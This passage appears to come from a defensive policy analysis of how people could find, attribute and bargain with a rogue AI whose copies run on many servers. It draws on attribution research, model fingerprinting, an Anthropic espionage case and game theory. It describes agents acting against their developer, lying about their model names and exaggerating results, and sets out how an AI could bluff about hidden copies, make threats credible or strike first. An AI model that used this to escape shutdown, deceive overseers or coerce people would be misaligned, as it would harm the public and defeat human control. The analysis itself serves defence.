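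Accidental outages can provide some of the same information. Suppose old traffic records show that a known host's attacks stopped at 7:00 a.m. London time on October 20 and started again that afternoon. The host probably needed something in the Google zone that was down. Checking the records harms nobody and doesn't alert the AI. It works only if the copy was running during the outage, somebody kept the records, and investigators know which outages to compare them with. The last condition can be hard to meet. When Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses by mistake in February 2026, many of those affected might not have realised that Cloudflare was the cause, Haranas reports.

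Companies could also compare their suppliers before anything fails. Ford suggests giving dependency data to a trusted third party. Zhai tested a method that lets cloud companies count the components they have in common without showing each other their full lists. If copies are running at two companies, a quick comparison could show defenders that both rely on the same network provider. The companies would need to agree on the method in advance, because collecting the data during an attack could take too long.

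### Would a large AI have anywhere to hide?

Defenders have good reason to be optimistic about large systems. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about three-fifths of the world market for cloud infrastructure, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips used for AI. A rogue AI running on 10,000 modern data-centre GPUs would need up to 18 MW for its servers alone. Few companies can supply that much computing power, and for the AI to stay hidden, an operator would have to overlook a very large customer or a large theft. Defenders might not need a full dependency graph if a handful of companies could search their own data centres and switch off most of the AI's computing power.

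Concentration also makes it harder for an AI to keep its copies independent. The AI could rent servers in five countries and still rely on one company's login system.

The three big cloud companies are unlikely to hold every copy. If each of an AI's ten copies has an independent 60% chance of being with one of them, the chance that they hold all ten is about 0.6%. Even if defenders could persuade companies with 95% of the market to help, the chance that those companies hold all ten would be only about 60%. In either case, a large AI would lose most of its capacity, which could be enough to end an attack, but a surviving copy could try to rebuild.

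A few companies also own many data centres. Haranas reports that drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites. A rogue AI with a customer account could also move to other sites unless AWS had identified the account. Halting deliveries from the few factories that make the chips would limit how many new servers an AI could rent or steal, but it would not help much in an emergency because the chips already installed would keep working for years.

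Cutting off the largest shared services would also do the most harm to others, because hospitals and emergency services use them too. The copies' dependence on a few big providers helps defenders most if those providers can find and suspend particular accounts, but to do that they have to tell a rogue AI from an ordinary customer, which is difficult.

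## Can defenders tell who or what is behind an attack?

Defenders can know where a machine is and what it depends on without knowing who is using it to attack others. Attribution is the work of establishing who or what carried out an attack and who is responsible for it. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe it as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels:

- Technical evidence covers how the intruders got in and what they did. It includes internet addresses, files and commands.
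- The conduct of the operation covers what the intruders prepared, what skills they needed and what they were after. Analysts combine the technical traces with other information and compare rival explanations.
- Responsibility covers who ordered the attack and why. This is partly a political judgement.

Investigators can often prove which weakness an intruder used, but the code rarely reveals a motive, so they need sources beyond the damaged computers to find one. When a large break-in at the US Defense Department, NASA and other agencies was discovered in 1998, investigators used intercepted communications, informants and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which could show whether anyone had installed communications equipment. They linked the break-in to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. If an AI had acted for itself, there would be no orders to intercept, and the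 best outside sources would probably be the records of AI developers and cloud companies.

Many of the clues that Rid and Buchanan describe come from human habits, so AI agents could weaken them.

| Clue | Earlier case | What an AI agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Hackers whom the US accused of working for China's military switched off their servers' check-ins at lunchtime, at night and on weekends, Shanghai time | Agents can work around the clock |
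| Language | The Careto spying program contained Spanish slang | A model can write in many languages |
| Skill and equipment | Few governments could have tested Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges | A model supplies skill cheaply, but not centrifuges to practise on |
| Slips | The operator of the Silk Road drug market reused a username from an old post that gave his real name | An AI has no earlier life online, but it can leave its logs behind, as the July agents did |

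Even against human attackers, working hours and language were only supporting evidence, because both are easy to fake.

Analysts also recognise hacking groups by their usual techniques, which an AI can copy from public descriptions. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 agents to imitate each of five groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. Depending on the group, 55 to 80% of the techniques the agents used in ten attacks on a simulated company network appeared in that group's official profile. Agents imitating all five groups used the same techniques in the early stages, so a defender who stopped an attack at that point couldn't have told the groups apart.

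The experiment gives analysts a good reason to put less weight on technique alone, but Balassone and colleagues go too far in calling the result the collapse of attribution by technique. Real groups share many techniques, so a 55 to 80% match is convincing only if the attack matches other groups' profiles much less well. The agents also never used custom malware, broke in through phishing emails, or destroyed evidence, though several of the real groups are known for doing so.

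### Five explanations to compare

If an attack seems to involve an AI, investigators have at least five explanations to consider:

- A person, such as a criminal, is directing an AI.
- A government is directing an AI.
- A company's test of an AI has gone wrong.
- A rogue AI is acting for itself.
- A person is pretending to be a rogue AI.

The table compares each pair, using "impostor" for the person who pretends.

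| Explanation | Evidence for it | Rival | Evidence for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Someone spends the ransom or sells the data | Government | The targets suit its aims, and servers from its past operations reappear |
| Criminal | Someone's instructions name the victims | Company test | A developer's logs contain the attack |
| Criminal | A person approves the main steps | Rogue AI | The attack keeps adapting after police cut off every known operator |
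| Criminal | The attackers present themselves as people | Impostor | A person's computer holds drafts of the "AI's" messages |
| Government | Spies intercept officials' orders | Company test | The attack stops when a developer ends a test |
| Government | Officials can call the attack off | Rogue AI | The agents ignore commands to stop |
| Government | Officials fund or direct the work | Impostor | The trail leads to a private person with no official contacts |
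| Company test | The agents run on the developer's computers and pursue the test's goal | Rogue AI | Copies run elsewhere and ignore the developer |
| Company test | The developer's records match the victim's | Impostor | No developer has a matching test, and a person's devices hold the attack tools |
| Rogue AI | Investigators find a copy choosing targets with nobody instructing it | Impostor | Investigators find a person writing the instructions or the messages |

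More than one explanation of an attack can be true at once. The July attack on Hugging Face came from a company's test, but the agents were acting against the company's wishes. A criminal could start an AI and then lose control of it, and a government could pose as a rogue AI. Investigators therefore need to ask who started the attack and, separately, who can stop it now.

A rogue AI is hardest to tell apart from a person using an AI, because both can attack at the same speed and scale. A message claiming to come from a rogue AI doesn't prove that one is responsible. Suppose people are behind 999 of every 1,000 attacks and a rogue AI is behind one. If only 1% of those people sign their demands as a rogue AI, and the real one always does, victims will receive about eleven such messages, one of them true.

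### Identifying the model

The best evidence of which model took part usually comes from the logs of the company hosting it. The company can compare the commands the victim recorded with the text its model produced. If the wording and times match, the model was almost certainly involved. OpenAI's transcripts made it possible to tell its two models apart in July. But when a model runs on a rented or hijacked server, its developer has no logs to check.

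Attackers sometimes expose their own logs. Pasquini and colleagues cite a July 2026 case in which the security firm Palo Alto Networks found an attacker's session logs and settings files, which showed that the model was DeepSeek and the harness was Hermes Agent.

Without logs, investigators can look for a fingerprint, which *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines as an identifiable signature that comes from a model's own characteristics. A watermark, by contrast, is a signal somebody adds on purpose. Models differ in their favourite words, sentence patterns and layout, so a classifier can learn to recognise their writing. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works as the text gets shorter, more heavily edited or more tightly constrained.

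| What the classifier had to do | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among eight models from different families, using full answers | 81% | 12.5% |
| Do the same after paraphrasing and removal of formatting and punctuation | 56% | 12.5% |
| Do the same with only 50 words of the altered text | 22–27% | 12.5% |
| Choose among the eight when the models had only rewritten a text they were given | 36% | 12.5% |
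| Choose between two related Llama models | 61–72% | 50% |

Accuracy on a victim's logs might be closer to the table's lower figures for the eight families, because the logs may contain little prose and the task dictates much of what an attacker types. However, Pasquini and colleagues cite a method called Trace that identified the right family out of seven in 98% of sessions from agents' typed commands alone. Trace was tested on one model per family in a single scenario, so it would probably do worse on an unfamiliar attack.

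Fine-tuning, or further training on new material, also changes the fingerprint. When Modarres and colleagues gradually strengthened the effect of fine-tuning on two models, the altered models became easier to distinguish from the originals. This helps an investigator who already has a sample of the altered version, but it makes tracing an altered copy back to its source harder. *SetPrint* (2026) offers a method for such tracing and reports better results than similar methods that need no training, but still describes tracing a model's origin from text alone as challenging.

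Modarres and colleagues also assumed that the true model was among the candidates. A classifier built this way would have misidentified the unreleased research model from July as some other model. Investigators need a classifier that can return "none of these", and they need developers to provide samples of unreleased models.

Pasquini and colleagues partly avoid this problem with decoys that require agents to give a model name as part of an ordinary connection. One decoy has already recorded an attack by a DeepSeek model that was not among the 15 they had studied. Their classifier identified the model with roughly 90% accuracy, mostly because of these names. Using only the agents' writing, it was right 45% of the time on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for guessing.

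The names are easy to falsify. When told to give a false name, agents did so in 92% of runs, and accuracy based on names fell from 95% to 8%. A classifier still identified the right model from the agents' writing in 77% of runs, but that figure is probably too high because the classifier had already seen these models do the same task on the same decoy.

Agents also gave false names without any instruction to lie. Nearly a third of runs included at least one false name, and 13 of the 15 models gave the name of the same retired Claude model at least once. One agent running on Grok 4.6 gave 41 different names, starting and ending with GPT-4o. An investigator who believed the name in the log could easily blame the wrong company.

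### Testing whether two models are the same

If investigators have captured a running copy, or can send it questions, they can test whether it is a model they already know. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the tester sends both models the same prompts many times and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. To see how large a difference chance alone produces, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the sets and measure the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the models probably aren't the same.

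A test that finds no difference between models doesn't prove that they are identical, because it may be too weak to detect one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that for smaller models, this kind of test detected a switch to a lower-precision version less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is roughly the false-alarm rate at the usual threshold. Running the same model on different software could also cause a false alarm.

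*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a cheaper test that asks for a single token at a time and compares how often each model gives each answer. On 165 models, the test could be set so that it wrongly matched different models and wrongly rejected identical ones equally often, 7.3% of the time. That is useful for checking one suspect. But if investigators compared a captured copy with all 165 models, they should expect

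164 × 0.073 ≈ 12

false matches as well as, probably, the right one. When the test had to name a model's family, it was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

These tests need repeated answers to chosen prompts, so a victim who has only logs can't use them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also assumes that the tester can run the known model without limit. If that model is secret, the tester would need the developer's help.

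Even if defenders identify a model with certainty, they may not know who is responsible for the attack. Thousands of people can download the same open model, and the model left on a machine may not be the one that attacked it. In Palisade's experiments, Claude agents left behind copies of Qwen.

### When the provider can see the accounts

When Anthropic investigated an attack in September 2025, it could see the attackers' accounts. Defenders would lack that advantage against an AI running on its own servers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The group persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic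 mapped the operation over ten days and banned accounts as it found them.

The company's records also showed how much people directed the AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests per second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in, using stolen credentials and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The victims would have seen the fast part of the attack, which could look the same whether or not a person was approving it.

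The 80 to 90% figure covers only the attacks themselves. According to CyberScoop's *China's ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the hardest part was building the framework that ran the agents, which people had to do. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results.

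Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. Klein said that its servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The attack roughly followed their working hours because a person had to approve the main steps. If the AI had needed no approval, defenders would not have had this clue.

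Outside experts questioned several parts of this account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces other defenders could search for, and that the techniques were all standard. Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wanted to know which tasks the AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in and how reliable its work was. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it reached its conclusion about China, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed that conclusion at the time.

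Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could use their own. She concluded that "they did want to be seen", perhaps to send the US government a message. That is speculation, but the published evidence can't rule it out.

These objections apply mostly to the link with China and to how much the AI contributed. They give little reason to doubt that whoever held the accounts used Claude to attack people, which Anthropic could see directly. But Anthropic saw only the use of Claude, so its records would not have shown any part of the operation that used another company's model.

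### What officials would do with each answer

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tested how much attribution would matter in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025 with different participants each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

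Each run took two hours. The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. At two points in the story, the participants had to recommend a response to the president.

At the start, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and other countries report similar attacks. The government doesn't know who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

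The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | What participants favoured | What it would mean for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war, and mobilising to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | An enemy to deter |
| Terrorists | Building a broad international coalition | A desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Locking down networks quickly to stop it spreading | An essential partner |

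The United States could hardly send forces to confront China near Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation against a rogue AI. If the United States mistakenly blamed China for an attack, it could lose the help it needed most. Participants in all four runs therefore wanted the government to invest in faster attribution. They also wanted a way to tell deliberate attacks from accidental ones, and a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI.

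Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, since it didn't know which systems were most vulnerable and would need help from the companies that built and ran them. Once they knew they faced a rogue AI, they wanted ways to counterattack, from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

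In two runs the participants discussed what to tell the public but did not agree on an answer. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that might be dangerous, while others feared people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

A tabletop exercise like this can show what experienced people ask for under pressure and which plans they find missing, but not how likely the scenario is or whether the recommendations would work. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise provides no evidence that China would cooperate. RAND built the question of attribution into the opening scene, so participants unsurprisingly found it important. The conflict between their recommendations is more informative, although the options RAND gave them may have influenced it.

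RAND plans further runs in which participants may have a way to attribute the attack quickly. In the existing runs, the organisers gave them a definite answer after a week. After the July attack, it took nearly nine days to establish whose agents were responsible, even with OpenAI's records, and Anthropic needed ten days to map an operation on its own service. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than an investigation. RAND's exercise gives some support to this, because participants said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, even if that action was disruptive.

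## How does doubt about its copies change the response to an AI's threats?

The rogue AI in RAND's exercise made no demands. One that did would probably back them with a threat, and defenders would have to decide whether to believe the threat when they might not have found all of the AI's copies.

A threat is credible if the other side believes the threatener would still carry it out after a refusal. This is hard because carrying out a threat usually hurts both sides. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980) notes that a threat is meant to deter beforehand, not to take revenge afterwards. After a refusal, the threatener may be better off not carrying it out. It therefore has to show in advance that it would have a reason to carry out the threat, or no choice. An AI threatening a power grid could make its threat credible more easily if it had copies on another grid.

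### Why the AI can't simply show its copies

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational states ever fight, since war is costly for both. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from a war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80, and no split can satisfy both.

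They could avoid this by telling each other how strong they are. Fearon argues that they often don't because each side has private information and reasons to misstate it. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to protect a plan. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army. Japan could have reduced its chances of winning by explaining how it planned to win.

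A rogue AI with copies elsewhere gains if defenders believe the copies exist, but a bluffing AI would also claim to have them. Giving the copies' addresses would prove they exist, but it would also tell defenders which servers to switch off. Defenders can't conclude much from a refusal to give addresses, because an AI has good reason to refuse whether it has fifty hidden copies or none.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that bluffing could work unusually well for AIs because their abilities are hard to measure and there is no record of earlier conflicts to learn from. He also expects people to be overconfident about winning. His argument rests on an analogy with states and assumes AIs about as powerful as humanity, so it is little help in judging how likely a conflict is. But bluffing could also work for a much weaker AI if nobody can count its copies, because its abilities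 would be hard to measure too.

### Which proofs would be convincing?

Fearon shows that an announcement usually changes nothing if making it involves no sacrifice or risk, since a weak state would make it as readily as a strong one. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already dismissed such warnings as "blustering". A signal is informative if sending it requires a sacrifice or risk that a weaker side would be unwilling to accept. The table applies this test to evidence that an AI might offer.

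| What the AI offers | What it would show | How it could mislead | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that it has copies abroad | Nothing | Any AI could write it | Nothing |
| Screenshots or server logs | Very little | A model could invent them | Little |
| Messages from machines in several countries | It can use those machines | They may all be relaying one copy's messages | The machines' addresses |
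| Replies after defenders cut off every host they know of | Something is running outside the map | It could be a single copy, or a person with a similar model | The route the replies take |
| Replies during a long regional blackout | Whatever is replying can run that long without the grid | A generator may be powering it | The route the replies take |
| A working copy, handed over | It probably has another | An AI indifferent to its own survival could do this too | The copy, with its files and logs |

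Messages from several countries are weaker evidence of multiple copies than they seem. A signal takes about 0.15 seconds to travel 15,000 km through optical fibre and back, so a machine in Sydney could relay answers from a copy in Helsinki without a delay that a person would notice. A small attack would show that the AI can do damage, but not that it would survive doing more.

Handing over a copy comes closest to Fearon's kind of signal, because an AI with a hundred copies would lose 1% of them, while an AI with only one would lose everything. Even so, defenders would learn only that at least one more copy probably exists, and the copy they received might help them find it.

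In theory, two sides can share secrets more safely if each can commit to revealing private information only under agreed conditions. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, a device for making such commitments lets the two sides reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. Their approach builds on games between computer programs that can condition their behaviour on each other's code. A government has no source code for the AI to inspect, so the AI would have little assurance that defenders would keep a promise not to use the addresses of its copies.

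### Comply, resist or shut down

If defenders can't verify the AI's claims, they have to act on probabilities. Suppose the AI demands something that would cost 10 to give and threatens an attack that would cost 100. The units don't matter, only the ratios. Let q be the probability that the AI could carry out the attack and survive. The model assumes that:

- The AI makes one demand, and complying ends the matter.
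- If defenders resist, the AI attacks when it would survive and otherwise does nothing.
- An attack does all of the damage or none of it.
- An attempted shutdown costs 5 in disrupted services, and it stops every copy that defenders have found before that copy can act.
- Any copy that defenders missed then carries out the whole attack, because it has little left to lose.
- Defenders know how many copies there are, find each one with a probability of 99% independently of the others, and choose the option with the lowest average cost.

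Complying costs 10. Resisting costs 100q on average, so it is cheaper than complying when q is below 0.1. A shutdown costs 5, plus 100 times the chance of missing at least one copy:

5 copies: 5 + 100 × 0.049 = 9.9

100 copies: 5 + 100 × 0.634 ≈ 68

With five copies, a shutdown leads to a slightly smaller loss than complying. A sixth copy raises the loss from a shutdown to 10.9, which is more than the loss from complying. If the searches aren't independent, the loss from a shutdown with a hundred copies could be anywhere from 6, when defenders find either all of them or none, to 105, when they always miss exactly one.

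Defenders need different information about the copies to resist an AI than to shut it down. To estimate q, they need to know what the copies rely on and whether any would keep running after the attack. To shut the AI down, they need to know where every copy is. They could therefore be in a good position to resist an AI that they have no hope of shutting down.

### What a better map is worth

If q is 0.3 and there are a hundred copies, defenders who can learn nothing more should comply, and they lose 10. If they could first find out for certain whether the AI would survive its attack, they would resist in the 70% of cases where it wouldn't, losing nothing, and comply in the other 30%. They would then lose 3 on average, so the information is worth 7.

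Certainty about the copies is worth less when the choice is already clear. If q is 0.01, defenders should resist even without it, and having it saves them only 0.9. If q is 0.9, they should comply even without it, and having it saves 1. Certainty saves the most, 9, when q is 0.1 and resisting and complying look equally good.

Real investigators won't be certain. With q at 0.3, a report that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the AI would survive, cuts the average cost to 6.4, so it is worth about half as much as certainty. A report that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because even if it concludes that the AI would not survive, there is still a 16% chance that the AI would, and defenders should still comply.

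Better searching for copies can also fail to change the decision.

| Chance of finding each of 100 copies | Chance of missing at least one | Average cost of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | 68 |
| 99.9% | 9.5% | 14.5 |
| 99.99% | 1% | 6 |

Reducing the miss rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, makes a shutdown far less dangerous, but complying still leads to a smaller loss. Reducing it tenfold again, to 0.01%, makes a shutdown the best choice and reduces the loss by 4. The model leaves out other benefits of finding copies, such as being able to monitor them, so it understates the value of the first improvement.

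### If the assumptions are wrong

The easiest assumption to doubt is that complying ends the demands. If each concession has an 80% chance of bringing another demand of the same size, complying leads to an average loss of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50. If a refusal would end the series, resisting then has a smaller average loss than complying whenever q is below 0.5, and so does a shutdown against up to 59 copies. If the chance of another demand is 90%, the average loss from complying rises to 100, and even the risky shutdown of a hundred copies is better than complying.

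The response also depends on what the AI demands. A payment leaves the balance of power about the same, unless the AI spends it on servers. Giving the AI computing power, or ending attempts to switch it off, would make its next threat stronger. Goldstein argues that a bargain over an off-switch is unusually hard to reach because the bargain itself shifts power. Defenders who make either concession can't count on the AI settling for the same terms later.

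The AI may also not care whether it survives. The July agents were trying to pass a test, for example, and a rogue AI could have some other goal that an attack would serve even if every copy stopped. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of being able to carry out its attack but only a 5% chance of doing so and surviving. If it values survival, resisting costs 5. If it doesn't, resisting costs 90. Defenders who think there is a 10% chance that it doesn't care should expect resisting to cost

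0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 90 = 13.5,

so they should comply. An AI that does want to survive therefore has a reason to pretend otherwise, and defenders would have difficulty testing this.

On the other hand, the model may overstate the danger because it assumes that an AI attacks whenever it can do so safely. Once its threat has been refused, an AI gains nothing by attacking unless it wants its next threat to be believed. The attack could still happen, however, if the AI had already set it to start automatically.

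Allowing for partial damage could change the result most. In the model, one missed copy can do as much harm as a hundred. That could be true of an attack that needs only a stolen password, but not of one that needs a lot of computing power. If the damage is proportional to the share of copies that escape, defenders who find 99% of them suffer average damage of 1. The average loss from a shutdown is then 6, whether there are five copies or a hundred. Defenders should therefore ask what a single surviving copy could do before they choose a shutdown.

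An AI could also threaten to create a risk of disaster rather than to cause one for certain. Schelling's example is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls out a gun. The driver speeds up until a fatal crash becomes possible, and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. This threat is believable because neither of them fully controls what happens at that speed, whereas nobody would believe a promise to crash deliberately. Similarly, an AI could cause small outages on the grid it needs, each with a 1 in 20 chance of growing into the full blackout. One such outage gives defenders an expected loss of 5, so they should resist. If they expect three outages, the chance of a blackout is 14%, and they lose less by complying. This threat can work even if q is zero, although the AI takes the same 14% risk of ending itself.

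### What the AI believes about the map

Defenders have to guess the AI's position, but the AI also has to guess how much defenders know. Suppose an AI with no spare copies gains 10 if its bluff works and loses 20 if defenders see through it, because its messages help them find it. Bluffing is worthwhile only if the AI thinks the chance of being found out is below one in three. A map of its copies could therefore deter bluffs despite having many gaps, provided the AI thinks the map might be good.

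Defenders then have the same problem as Japan. They can prove how much they know by listing the copies they have found, but the AI can then move those copies. If they only say that they know where the copies are, the AI has no reason to believe them.

Routinely publishing good news can also backfire. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a defender has an AI adviser that knows whether the defender is strong or weak and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the adviser discloses this and the attacker stays away. An attacker who hears nothing can then infer that the defender is weak, and on average the defender does worse than with no adviser. Committing in advance to saying nothing in either case avoids this problem. Governments therefore have a good reason to set a fixed rule about what they publish during a search, instead of deciding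 according to how well the search is going.

### What happens to ransomware victims

Companies already face threats they can't verify. In double extortion, criminals lock a victim's files and claim to have copied them, then demand money to unlock the files and to keep the copies private. The victim may not know what the criminals took, and can't check whether they delete it after being paid.

Some claims of data theft are false. In June 2024 the LockBit gang said it had stolen data from the US Federal Reserve, but the files it published came from Evolve Bank & Trust, a much smaller institution. That year Tom Meurs and colleagues modelled double extortion as a game in which only the criminals know whether they have copied anything. They found that, with realistic values, criminals would probably claim to have stolen data whether or not they had. A rogue AI has the same incentive to claim that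 it has hidden copies.

Criminals also break their promises to victims who pay. Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims in the United States, paid a gang $22 million in 2024. The gang's leaders apparently kept the money and disappeared, and a second group then demanded payment for the same data. PowerSchool, which makes software for schools, paid after a theft in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the thieves deleting the files. Five months later, someone used the data to extort school districts. When British police and their partners seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, they found data from victims who had already paid.

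Ransomware victims have become less willing to pay. Coveware, a firm that handles ransomware cases, reported that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Where criminals had stolen data but not locked anything, 19% paid. Better backups explain some of the decline, and Coveware's clients may not be typical. But victims who pay criminals to delete stolen data can't check that every copy is gone, which is a good reason to refuse.

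The model can include the chance that the AI breaks its promise. If an AI that could survive its attack has a 30% chance of attacking even after defenders comply, the expected loss from complying is 10 + 30q, and resisting has the lower expected loss whenever q is below about 0.14 instead of 0.1. Ransomware gangs have some reason to keep their word, because future victims will hear if they don't, but an AI that needs only one large concession would not have that reason.

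Ransomware is an imperfect comparison. A rogue AI might threaten a power grid, and a government can't accept that risk as readily as a company can accept a leak of embarrassing files. Ransomware groups also make thousands of threats, so investigators can learn how often they bluff, but nobody has such a record for rogue AIs.

### Can anyone punish an AI they can't find?

Governments often try to prevent attacks by threatening to retaliate. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models what happens when a government can't be sure whom to punish. In the model, several attackers may get the chance to strike one defender, who sees only an imperfect clue to the culprit. An attacker strikes if its gain is greater than the extra punishment it expects for striking. The defender retaliates if the benefit of punishing a suspect outweighs the risk that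 the suspect is innocent.

Attackers in this model can avoid blame when the defender suspects another attacker. If one of them attacks more often, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues cite the 2018 Winter Olympics, when, according to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame.

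A rogue AI's attacks could give a hostile state cover for its own. Suppose a government retaliates only when it is more than 50% sure who attacked, and the state is behind six of every ten attacks of a certain type, so the government retaliates against it. If a rogue AI then adds five attacks that look the same, the state is behind only six of fifteen, or 40%, and can attack without fear of retaliation. To deter the state, the government would then need a way to tell the state's attacks from the AI's.

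But better attribution doesn't always improve deterrence. In the model, reducing false alarms improves it, as does detecting more attacks without making the culprit harder to identify. Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. Refining a clue that already leads to retaliation can also weaken it. Baliga and colleagues imagine that American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack comes from a North Korean server without that code, the investigators become less sure that North Korea is responsible and less willing to retaliate. With the values in their example, North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

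A well-known fingerprint for an AI model could have the same effect, since an attack without it would look less like that model's work. This result depends on attackers knowing what the defender can detect, and an improvement they don't know about can only help the defender.

Baliga and colleagues assume that retaliation always harms a guilty attacker. That assumption fails for an AI that nobody can locate, because defenders could be certain which AI attacked them and still have no target. If defenders blame the right AI 90% of the time but can reach only a tenth of its copies, it would lose an average of about 9% of them per attack, and it could replace those.

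Punishment also has to depend on behaviour. If defenders intend to delete every copy they find whatever the AI does, it has no reason to hold back. To deter it, they would have to leave it something to lose, such as copies they have found but will leave alone while it behaves. Few governments would want to make that offer to an AI outside anyone's control, and the AI might not believe them. Making attacks fail will probably work better than threatening the AI, and it doesn't require knowing where the AI is. Defenders can still threaten people or companies that knowingly help the AI, since they can usually be found.

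### Striking early or waiting

Schelling compares the fear of a surprise attack to meeting an armed burglar in one's own house at night. Both people might prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, set out to test whether rational players could become trapped in this way. In one version, which also appears in his book, each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, −0.5 if it waits while the other attacks, and 0 if both attack. Let P be the chance that the other side attacks for no good reason:

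waiting: (1 − P) × 1 + P × (−0.5) = 1 − 1.5P

attacking: (1 − P) × 0.5 + P × 0 = 0.5 − 0.5P

Waiting is better as long as P is below 0.5. Schelling found this threshold where he had expected that fear might build up gradually as each side worried about the other's worries. Both sides wait if neither side's P exceeds the threshold, and both attack at once if either's does. If this holds for a rogue AI, defenders can wait safely without being sure of its intentions, but a small change in what either side believes could suddenly end the peace.

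The threshold depends on how much a side gains by striking first. Fearon shows that peace can't last if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of what is at stake. Suppose defenders have a 90% chance of winning if they strike first and a 40% chance if the AI does, and the combined losses are 30% of what is at stake. The 50-point advantage from striking first exceeds those losses, so neither side can trust the other to wait, even if both would prefer peace.

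Schelling calculated that if each missile has an even chance of destroying its target, an attacker needs just over 200 to reduce a force of 200 missiles to below 100. Reducing a force of 800 to below 100 takes more than 2,400. He concluded that large numbers could make both sides calmer, since neither had much hope of disarming the other. By the same reasoning, an AI with five copies has more cause to fear a shutdown, and more reason to attack before it happens, than an AI with a hundred. Defenders preparing to shut down an AI with few copies should therefore hide their preparations. However, the calm that kept both nuclear powers safe could give a rogue AI time to grow.

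That growth is the best argument for striking early. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks both happen because, when power shifts quickly, the side gaining power can't convincingly promise not to use its advantage later. Goldstein expects AI's improving abilities to shift power in this way. A rogue AI could also gain power just by copying itself, and Zhou and Freeman expect the number of small replicators to double within days.

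However, waiting gives defenders time to search. The table shows the average cost of a shutdown at each point. It starts with five copies and a 1% chance of missing each, and assumes the number of copies doubles every three days.

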